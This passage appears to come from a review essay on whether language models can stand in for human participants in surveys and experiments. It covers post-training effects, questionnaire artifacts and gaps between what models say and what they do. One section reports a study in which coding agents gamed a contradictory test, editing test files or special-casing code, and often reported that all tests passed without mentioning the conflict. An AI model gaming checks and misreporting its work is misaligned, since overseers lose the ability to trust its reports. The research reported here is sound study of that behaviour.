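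Models may reproduce human behavior more closely when they have more information about each person. Ku and colleagues describe another team's work in which models read transcripts of two-hour interviews and then answered survey questions as the interviewee. The models reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers.

Predicting who will respond most strongly to a treatment is harder still. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, ran three foreign-policy experiments on GPT-4o, some with single participants and some with groups that discussed the question first. In five of six group comparisons, the treatment moved simulated and human groups in the same direction. They also checked, for 108 combinations of treatment and personal trait, whether the trait changed how strongly individuals responded.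 The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them (84%), but in all 91 the trait made no significant difference in either sample. In the other 17, the trait made a significant difference only among people (six cases) or only among simulated participants (eleven), so GPT-4o never correctly identified a trait that mattered.

With a quarter of the human data, the average error in the estimated treatment effect was about 0.086. Adding the simulated answers by the most favorable method tested reduced the error to about 0.085.

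### Spread, and why answers bunch together

People disagree, and a good simulation should disagree in the same proportions. The largest test of this is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 datasets covering opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and economic choices. For each question they compare the distribution of human answers, P, with the model's predicted distribution, Q, and with an equal split among the options, U:

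S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, while the model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. One would have to move 20% of the answers to correct the model and 26.7% to correct an equal split, so the model scores 25. (The benchmark itself uses an average for each dataset in the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero.)

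The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than predicting an equal split among the answers. Models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices such as which gamble to take. On questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and what is funny, even the best models often did worse than an equal split. Scores rose with model size, so the newest models may well do better. Giving a model more time to reason did not help.

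In these tests and others, model answers usually vary less than human ones. Some of the reasons are not specific to language models.

A model that gives its best guess of each person's answer will produce answers that vary less than the real ones. If the information it has about people explains half the variance in their answers, its best guesses will have half the variance, and their standard deviation will be √0.5, or about 71%, of the real one. Ku and colleagues measured this ratio at 67% to 85% for their three language models and 72% for the random forest, which was not trained to be helpful or polite. Low temperature settings push a language model further toward its best guess.

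Sparse descriptions of the participants make this worse. In the Taiwanese survey, a statistical model given only demographic facts was right 47.0% of the time, barely better than the 46.6% from always guessing the most common answer. A simulated person described only by age, sex and education therefore lacks most of what makes real people answer differently from one another.

Training matters too. A base model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and its cost for getting the probabilities wrong is

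Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) is how often people give answer x and q(x) is the model's probability for it. If people sometimes give an answer and the model's probability for it approaches zero, the cost grows without limit, so the model has to leave room for minority answers. Post-training on human preferences reverses the roles. The model produces answers, and a score depends on how good those answers are. An answer that the model never gives costs it nothing, even if many people would have given it. The "correct answer" effect in GPT-3.5, where nearly every run gave the same reply, is what one would expect from an extreme case of this.

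Hu and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where nearly all people agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. They estimate that post-training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the range of their answers.

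Safety training alone is too simple an explanation for the limited variety in models' answers. Ku and colleagues tested versions of their models with the tendency to refuse requests removed, and the spread of answers grew slightly in one model and shrank in the other two. Models also don't always vary less than people. In Zhu and colleagues' group experiments, members of simulated groups ended up closer together than people did on two of three tasks, but on the third, members of one kind of simulated group disagreed slightly more than people did.

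### Comparing models before and after post-training

Shapira and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what post-training changes. They took 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, and tested which one better predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round.
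- In persuasion, a seller who may know a product's quality recommends it, and a buyer decides whether to buy, over 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a single item.
- In the repeated matrix games, people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, the model read the rules and everything that had happened before the person had to choose. Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability it gave each possible choice as the next word. If a model gave "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the rest on irrelevant words, they rescaled these to 0.60 and 0.40. They then correlated the probabilities with what people had done, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

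They left out comparisons where either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid choices, or where both models predicted poorly (a correlation below 0.3). They also ran the test on two kinds of decision with no history: 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

| Setting | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
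| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The reversal also appears within the games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion show the same reversal, although the post-trained models' first-round leads there (39 to 33 and 30 to 23) are small enough to be due to chance.

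Shapira and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that post-training moves models' predictions toward what people ought to do, which helps when people behave that way. The pattern rules out general damage from post-training, which would make post-trained models predict worse than base models everywhere. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62, and post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than base models' were (0.41 against 0.28). Once a game has a history, people hold grudges, return favors and react to broken promises, and the equilibrium describes their choices less well.

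Shapira and colleagues gave base models plain text and post-trained models the chat format they were trained on, so they checked whether this difference could explain the result. Base models still won five times as often when both got plain text, and the ratio was about the same when both got the chat format. Changing the prompt's wording also had little effect. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the models were asked to predict what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player.

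The size of base models' advantage varied by game. Among the largest models, the median gap in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, both large, but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games. Alibaba's Qwen models are the largest family in the test, but the result doesn't depend on them, since base models also won most of the comparisons in each of the six next-largest families.

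The other limits are harder to dismiss. All 120 pairs are open-weight models, because the companies behind the leading closed models don't release base versions. The people in the multi-round games played against language models, though none knew this for certain, and they might have treated human opponents differently.

Some of the base models' advantage may come from a measurement method that favors them. Shapira and colleagues read next-word probabilities from every model, even when the prompt asked for a prediction. Hu and colleagues found that post-trained models predict people much better when they state percentages ("Option A: 30%") than when researchers read their next-word probabilities. This could also help explain why large post-trained models beat base models overall on SimBench, where the post-trained models stated percentages. However, SimBench consists of single questions with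 no history, on which Shapira and colleagues would expect post-trained models to do well anyway.

### How a reward changes the odds

Shapira and colleagues derive their proposed cause from the mathematics of training on human preferences. Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability of giving response x, and let r(x) be a reward that is higher for responses people approve of. The goal of training is to find new probabilities π(x) that maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)), so a small β allows large changes.

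At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) to be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where ∝ means that one then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new model keeps the base model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

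Suppose another player has just broken a promise. The base model has learned from human text that people retaliate 60% of the time and forgive 40%. Raters prefer forgiveness, which gets a reward 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds of forgiving start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Training multiplies them by e^(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.39, which raises them to about 4.93. The trained model therefore forgives about 83% of the time.

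This calculation doesn't remove the knowledge that people retaliate. The base probabilities are still in the formula, but the reward outweighs them. With β = 0.25, the model would forgive 97% of the time, so its answers would look almost all the same. If raters had no preference between forgiving and retaliating, the odds would stay at 60 to 40.

Training with rewards doesn't always make a model's answers less varied, though. If the base model retaliated 90% of the time, the same training would lower that rate to about 55%. Its answers would vary more than before, but they would still be a worse guide to what people do.

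The formula fits the switch after the first round rather well. There is nothing to forgive or avenge in round one, so a preference for forgiving responses has little effect there. But this explanation is plausible but largely untested. Shapira and colleagues did not measure the rewards behind any of their models, and they acknowledge that they can't exclude other mechanisms. The formula also describes the ideal end point of one kind of training, while post-training usually includes imitating example answers too.

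Developers can also train a model specifically to reproduce human behavior. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama further trained on data from psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than its base model, and Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to Centaur keeping the base model's variety. The ordinary post-trained version of Llama scored 16.6, mainly because it did well on questions where people agree.

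### Predicting people and acting like them

If training rewards forgiveness, a model that forgives more often than people do is working as intended. The gap between its forgiveness rate and the human rate then roughly measures how much the training achieved, and should not be counted as an error. The base model's rate is closer to the human one, but few people would prefer it as a negotiator for that reason.

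A model that acts differently from people may still be able to predict them, just as a mediator can expect both sides to retaliate without wanting to retaliate herself. Predicting people and acting like them are hard to separate in a base model, because continuing a transcript of a game means predicting what the person in it did next. A post-trained model can do one without the other, which is presumably why the percentages it states match human behavior more closely than its own choices do.

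Models can forecast experimental results well when asked directly. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. According to *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025), GPT-4 also picked the right outcome for about 78% of 319 published field experiments, though it did worse on studies of gender and on those outside the West.

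But post-trained models' predictions have their own bias toward rational choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of human decisions. Both when simulating people and when predicting them, the models stayed too close to expected value theory, on which a person always takes the option that pays most on average. Suppose one lottery pays $10 with a 60% chance and otherwise $2, and another pays $7 with an 80% chance and otherwise $1. Under the theory, everyone would choose the first, because it is worth $6.80 on average and the second $5.80, but real people are less consistent. This is compatible with the post-trained models' success on lotteries in Shapira and colleagues' tests, since a model can predict people better than its base version does and still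 overestimate how rational they are.

People make the same mistake about each other. When Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models and people to interpret someone else's decisions, the models' interpretations were highly correlated with people's, because both assumed that the other person was choosing rationally. A model can therefore be wrong about how people decide because it shares the human view. The bias may also depend on the task. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger and more advanced, they answer questions about preferences more like humans do, but the advanced models often give the rational answer to questions about beliefs.

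Still, not every departure from human behavior is a success of training. A small Llama model reacted to a credibility label much more strongly than people do, and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever political option came last, but nobody set out to produce either behavior. The size of a gap doesn't show that the developer intended it. That requires other evidence, such as a written specification or the preferences the developer trained on.

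## Whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a model

A gap between a model and people can also come from the test itself. Suppose two people fill in an honesty questionnaire, rating statements such as "I admit my mistakes" from 1 to 5. One is honest and describes herself accurately, while the other chooses whichever answer people approve of. Both average 4.5. Her score is a fair guide to whether she will lie when nobody can check, but his only shows that he knows which answers sound good.

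To compare the scores of two groups, researchers need a test with measurement invariance, meaning that its scores reflect the same trait in the same way in both. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for people, treats this as a necessary condition for valid comparisons. A standard way to describe an answer x is

x = τ + λθ + ε

where θ is the trait, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is the expected answer when θ is zero, and ε is noise. Suppose people answer like the first respondent, with τ = 0 and λ = 0.9, and models answer like the second, with τ = 4.5 and λ = 0. A very honest person (θ = 5) then scores 4.5, and so does every model, however dishonest it is.

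Tests often lack strict invariance even between human populations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, uses a well-known index of how much people value freedom and equality. The index lacks invariance across countries, and its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects invariance as a requirement. So a comparison can be useful without strict invariance, but its usefulness depends on how, and how badly, the link between score and trait fails.

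### Recognizing the experiment

A model whose training data includes a classic experiment may act out the published result instead of reacting to the situation. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to tell the two apart with 41,904 trials of seven experiments.

Bose ran each experiment in its textbook version and in a new version with the same structure but invented content. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented it as a routine task. Some also gave the model a one-sentence personality. Four of the experiments are easy to compare with human results:

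- In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which line matches a reference line after several other people, who secretly work for the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. The score is how often the participant goes along with them.
- Anchoring is the pull of a number mentioned beforehand on a later estimate. An index of 0 means no pull, and 1 means that the estimate follows the number completely.
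- The framing score is the share who choose a sure option when the wording stresses gains, minus the share who choose it when the wording stresses losses.
- The sunk cost score is how much more often participants continue a failing project when they have already invested in it.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, without a personality sentence.

| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | New version, unnamed | New version, named | People |
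|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0.35 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity trials, the model stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway. Telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment comes close to telling it to conform, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the experiment. Bose did not try giving the wrong name, which would have helped to show whether it did.

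The unnamed textbook trials are better evidence about contamination. In them, the model was given a famous task in its familiar form, but it neither conformed nor showed a framing effect. Either it did not recognize the experiments, or recognizing them did not change its behavior.

Memory is a better explanation for one result from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, it conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials, not far from the human rate. With strings of symbols in place of lines, it conformed in 3.8%. A researcher who used only the textbook version would have reported conformity close to the human level. (The symbol task was also harder for the Llama models, so memory may not explain the whole drop.)

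Anchoring depended on what the model knew. On general-knowledge questions, it ignored the anchor and gave the answer it knew. On questions about invented quantities, it more or less repeated the anchor, which is arguably reasonable when the prompt contains no other information. People are usually in between, because they know a little about most things. The model's average score across the two kinds of question was 0.48, almost the same as the human 0.49, but it didn't behave like people on either kind.

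The sunk cost fallacy never appeared under any prompt. The scenarios stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may have made the answer too easy.

In the fifth experiment, participants divide points between members of their own group and another group, and people favor their own even though the groups are arbitrary. Gpt-oss-120B often refused the task, and its refusal rate varied with the prompt. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% in the textbook version but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% in the version with invented groups. In the named textbook version, adding either personality sentence cut refusals to 2.5% or less. The remaining answers showed some favoritism, but refusals removed different trials in each condition, so the answers are hard to compare across conditions or with people's answers.

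The effect of the personality sentences varied by experiment. Describing the model as skeptical and comfortable with disagreement ended conformity in all three models that Bose tested for it. In the named framing experiment, the same sentence reversed the framing effect. In a sixth experiment, on returning favors, models given the cooperative personality always agreed to a costly request and those given the skeptical one almost never did, whether or not the other party had done a favor first. These sentences work like instructions, so the results don't show what an agreeable or disagreeable character would do.

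The last experiment failed for a different reason. It tested whether the model, as people tend to, overestimates how many others share its preferences. Bose compared the model's estimates with the preferences in repeated runs of the same model. Those runs nearly always agreed, so the model seemed to *underestimate* agreement, by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Repeated runs of one model are not a population, so they were the wrong comparison group.

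All these results except those on conformity come from one model, and each version used a single scenario. They are better evidence that a human-like score can arise in different ways than of how often each way occurs.

### Changes in wording and format

A model may respond more to the familiarity of a text than to its meaning, and recognition is one case of this broader problem. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues changed a few words, or even one letter, in 30 of these scenarios in ways that greatly changed the meaning. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The researchers gave both sets to four models, including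 Centaur, the Llama version trained on psychology experiments.

All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The next table shows why. Its first column of figures gives the correlation between each respondent group's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios, and the second gives the average change in rating.

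| Respondents | Correlation, original and reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |

In one scenario, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average and GPT-4o mini rated it −3.90. When "shame" was changed to "shave", the human average rose to 0.48, but the model's rating barely changed, at −3.82. The model also gave almost the same high rating to a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners as to one to release wrongfully convicted prisoners.

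The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their correlations in the table do not differ significantly from the human one after correcting for multiple tests, though in a separate analysis rewording affected their ratings differently from people's. People may also have missed some of the changes. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests that many read it as helping him across. These are also older models, and newer ones may well read more carefully. But the result shows that even a correlation of 0.99 on familiar items doesn't establish that people and models are judging the same thing.

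A model's answers can also depend on features of a test that have nothing to do with meaning. Bin Tareaf's swap of two options, which lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, is an extreme example. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), models and people chose which of six potions to learn to brew. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur tended to choose the first potion on the list, and Qwen3 32B preferred later ones. GPT-5 and the 175 human participants showed no such preference. If those four models' choices were used to measure curiosity about a particular potion, the result would partly reflect its place on the list.

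The answer format can change how models rank. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measured the same tendencies by having models rate statements about themselves and, separately, choose among actions in short scenarios. The two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

What came earlier in the conversation matters as well. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a standard test of impatience, consisting of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The test estimates a rate k at which delayed money loses value, so that an amount A in D days is worth

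A/(1 + kD)

today. Someone who finds $11 today as good as $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25. In people, k is stable enough over a year for psychologists to treat it as a trait. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' k 2.8-fold in a new conversation. When the models had already answered the questions once and the same sentence came as a follow-up, k rose 12.6-fold. The models apparently took the repeated questions as a request for different answers. Measuring before and after a change is an ordinary design in psychology, but here much of the effect came from the design.

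### Personality and value questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest human tests to give a model, and researchers have given models hundreds of thousands of questionnaire items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with large human samples on 29 measures of personality and risk-taking. Leaving out noise, they describe an answer as

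x = m + k(θ − m) + b

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is a habit of answering high or low regardless of content. The sign k (not the discount rate above) is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed one such as "I keep my cool".

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second, which gives θ = 4 and b = 0. A model that answers 4 to both has θ = 3 and b = 1, so it is not anxious but tends to choose high numbers. If the questionnaire contained only statements of the first kind, the person and the model would both score 4.

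The same reasoning applies to a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on ordinary statements will score low on reversed ones, but if they differ mainly in answering habits, they will score high on both or low on both. Under this statistical model, habits account for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences, where ρ is the correlation between respondents' average scores on the two kinds of statement. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, so habits account for 9% of the differences among people and 84% among models. Across all five personality traits, habits account for 9% to 16% of the differences among people and 81% to 90% among models.

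This also undermines the common practice of checking whether a questionnaire's items give consistent results. Models looked very consistent on measures with few or no reversed items, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced measures. Tasks where models chose between gambles did no better than statements about themselves.

The 84% describes differences between models, so it would be high even if every model had the same strong trait. But the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale, as expected if content had little influence. Most of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, had about half the bias of the open ones, but still more than the average person.

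Reversed items would not expose the second respondent in the honesty example, because he agrees with the honest statements and disagrees with the dishonest ones. Meyer and colleagues' method would count his answers as a trait. Models also seem prone to giving approved answers. Contreras reports that Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers moved toward the approved end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as a questionnaire went on, and that the shift was larger in more capable models. More capable models may therefore have less of the bias that reversed items can detect but more of this bias toward approved answers, which those items miss. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), which discusses both value and personality scales, identifies a related weakness: it is often obvious what an item measures.

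Even consistent differences between models may not follow human categories. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a single dimension accounts for 47.1% of the variation in 50 models' scores on 45 human questionnaires.

Other researchers think that personality questionnaires do work on models. Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models more than half a million questionnaire items. According to Contreras's summary, measures that should agree correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 in the largest models. When a prompt assigned a personality, the model's later writing changed in the expected direction. This is good evidence that a questionnaire can register an assigned personality, but weaker evidence about how a model behaves when none has been assigned.

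In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were unfair to models because broad traits barely predict what people do either. In people, a trait's correlation with a specific behavior rarely exceeds 0.20, while an intention's correlation with the matching behavior is about 0.47. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully each model meant to play a card game, and then had each model do the task. They compared each model with itself under dozens of settings.

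When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between models' answers and their behavior averaged 0.40 on tests of honesty, sycophancy (going along with others' views) and risk-taking, close to the human figure. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. But when the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. For honesty, measured by how models express and revise their confidence, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Just two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. For sycophancy, the questionnaire had apparently worked as an instruction, and the models acted in line with the answers they had just given.

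Perhaps questionnaires fail because their topics suit people and not models. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and giving them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five stable dimensions. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary responses. The average correlation between the models' answers and these ratings was 0.09.

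Only wordiness showed a sizable correlation (0.40) between how models described themselves and how people rated them, and with 25 models even that could be chance. For caution the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the mismatch on caution. The highest correlation two noisy measures can have is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for caution is above 0.7.

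Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar mismatch in advice. They turned questionnaire statements into more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas in which a user wants a recommendation. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive option.

### What models say and what they do

If a model's answers don't predict its advice, they may not predict its actions either. Ozer and Nti, who study crime, tested this using workplace shortcuts. In the first part of their study, seven models read dilemmas that offered an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as "skipped" to make the results look clean. The pressure on the models ranged from none to a threat of shutdown. In half of the dilemmas, the researchers told the models to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation.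 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of its 200 dilemmas. When told to assume human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals.

In the second part, five of the models worked as coding agents on 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, which no honest solution could achieve. The researchers counted it as cheating if a model edited the test file or wrote a program that satisfied the contradictory test.

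| Model | Chose the shortcut in dilemmas | Cheated on coding tasks | Clearly explained the conflict when cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini after the planned study. The other two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose nearly all the shortcuts in the dilemmas and cheated on 83 and 78 of their 120 coding tasks. Of the four models that never chose a shortcut, two never cheated and two cheated most of the time.

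GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own program to satisfy the faulty test, never editing the test file, and then typically reported that all tests passed. The models that cheated mentioned the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of cases, so they had usually detected it.

For the five original models at three levels of pressure, the rank correlation between choosing shortcuts and cheating was 0.30 (p = 0.27). This estimate is imprecise, and nine of the 15 points have a shortcut rate of zero, which leaves little variation to compare with cheating. The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models is more informative, because they all had perfect scores in the dilemmas, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate was 86% and the Claude models' was 0%.

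In a later experiment, Ozer and Nti told models that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. No model cheated in any of 280 runs. The original instructions left unclear whether the specification or the tests came first, and some models may have treated the tests as the real requirement, whereas the dilemmas made it fairly obvious which option was the shortcut. The two parts of the study therefore differ in how clear the shortcut was, as well as in whether they measured what models say or what they do. A cleaner comparison would describe the same coding task to a model and ask what it would do.

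Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for concealment, because a model that believed the tests came first could have said so, as Kimi usually did.

People also act differently from what they say. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to these businesses, over 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. A correlation of 0.30 would not be unusual in people, since it falls between the typical human figures for traits and for intentions. So a gap between what models say and what they do doesn't make them unlike people, but it does make consistently good answers to described dilemmas poor evidence that a model will behave well as an agent.

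### Evidence that a test carries over

A researcher can check whether a model recognizes a human test by showing it the materials without the title or authors and asking it to identify the study. *CogGym* (2026) describes doing this for 175 experiments. But a model can be familiar with a type of experiment without being able to name the paper, so it also helps to rewrite the test with new content and see whether the result holds.

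Molinaro and colleagues reworked their potion game, first turning the potions into acrobatic moves and then replacing all the key terms with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets". They also ran a different experiment on choosing goals, and had GPT-5.4 operate the same kind of screen that people had used. Most of the differences between the models and people remained. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had learned poorly in the original potion game, did much better with acrobatic moves, though not with invented words, so a single version would have given a misleading picture of that model.

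Researchers should also write new versions that change the meaning in ways that ought to change the answer, as Schröder and colleagues did. A model that gives every version the same answer is consistent, but it may be ignoring the content.

If a test measures a general trait, other tests of that trait should give similar results. A model that seems cautious in a questionnaire should also tend to choose safer gambles and give more careful advice, even when the researcher varies the order of the options and includes reverse-worded items. If only the questionnaires agree with one another, their agreement may be due entirely to their shared format.

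The most useful evidence that a test measures the same thing in a model would be that its scores predict the model's behavior in a separate conversation, on a task that doesn't resemble the test. People should judge at least some of that behavior. Contreras found that models' self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only at 0.18 with human ratings of the same kind of responses.

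Even when a questionnaire predicts a model's behavior, it may not measure anything specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers about themselves correlated with their own behavior at 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves correlated with that behavior at 0.35. A questionnaire can therefore predict what a model will do because models tend to behave alike. To show that it measures a disposition of one particular model, researchers have to show that the model's own scores predict its behavior better than other models' scores do.

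## Different stakes and different roles

Even if a test measures the same trait in people and models, people and models may have different reasons to act on it. Someone who keeps $7 of $10 in a dictator game takes that money home, but a model that makes the same choice has only written down a number.

People who take part in experiments want the payment, but they usually have other motives too. They may care what the experimenter thinks of them, feel guilty about lying, or worry that a recruitment website will ban them for false answers. By the twentieth question they may also be tired or bored. A model has no use for the money and starts each new conversation fresh, so payment and punishment are only text in its prompt. Guilt is harder to classify, because a post-trained model may refuse to lie as a result of training that rewarded refusals. This training can discourage lying in some of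 the ways guilt does in people, whether or not the model feels anything.

### Real and imaginary money

These differences matter more in tasks where the motives change human behavior more. For choices between money now and more money later, they seem to matter little. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) reports that people choosing between imaginary payments were about as patient as people choosing between real ones, and that their answers varied no more.

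Cooperation appears to depend on whether the stakes are real. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Vlaev in which, when the game was hypothetical, people overestimated how cooperative they and others would be. Risk-taking also depends on real money. In a 2002 study, Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more cautious about gambles as real payoffs grew.

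Raising the stakes often changes behavior less than one might expect. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants. Larger sums made dictators give a slightly smaller share and hardly changed offers in the ultimatum game. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) tested four reasoning errors, including anchoring, on 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some students got no reward for correct answers, some got a standard reward, and some could earn a hundred times that, which was more than a month's income. The very high stakes made students take 40% longer to answer but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

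The lack of real pay is a weak explanation for gaps between models and people in anchoring or patience, but a stronger one for gaps in cooperation or risk-taking.

### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

Promising a model money seems to do little. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Some prompts promised money for each correct answer, and some told the model to behave like a human participant, but neither made a detectable difference. The models already got every addition right, so pay couldn't have improved their scores on that task, but they solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles. A cap on response length may have kept them from working longer on the hard tasks.

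A model might be indifferent to money and still care about other outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. Other models judged the texts without seeing what was at stake.

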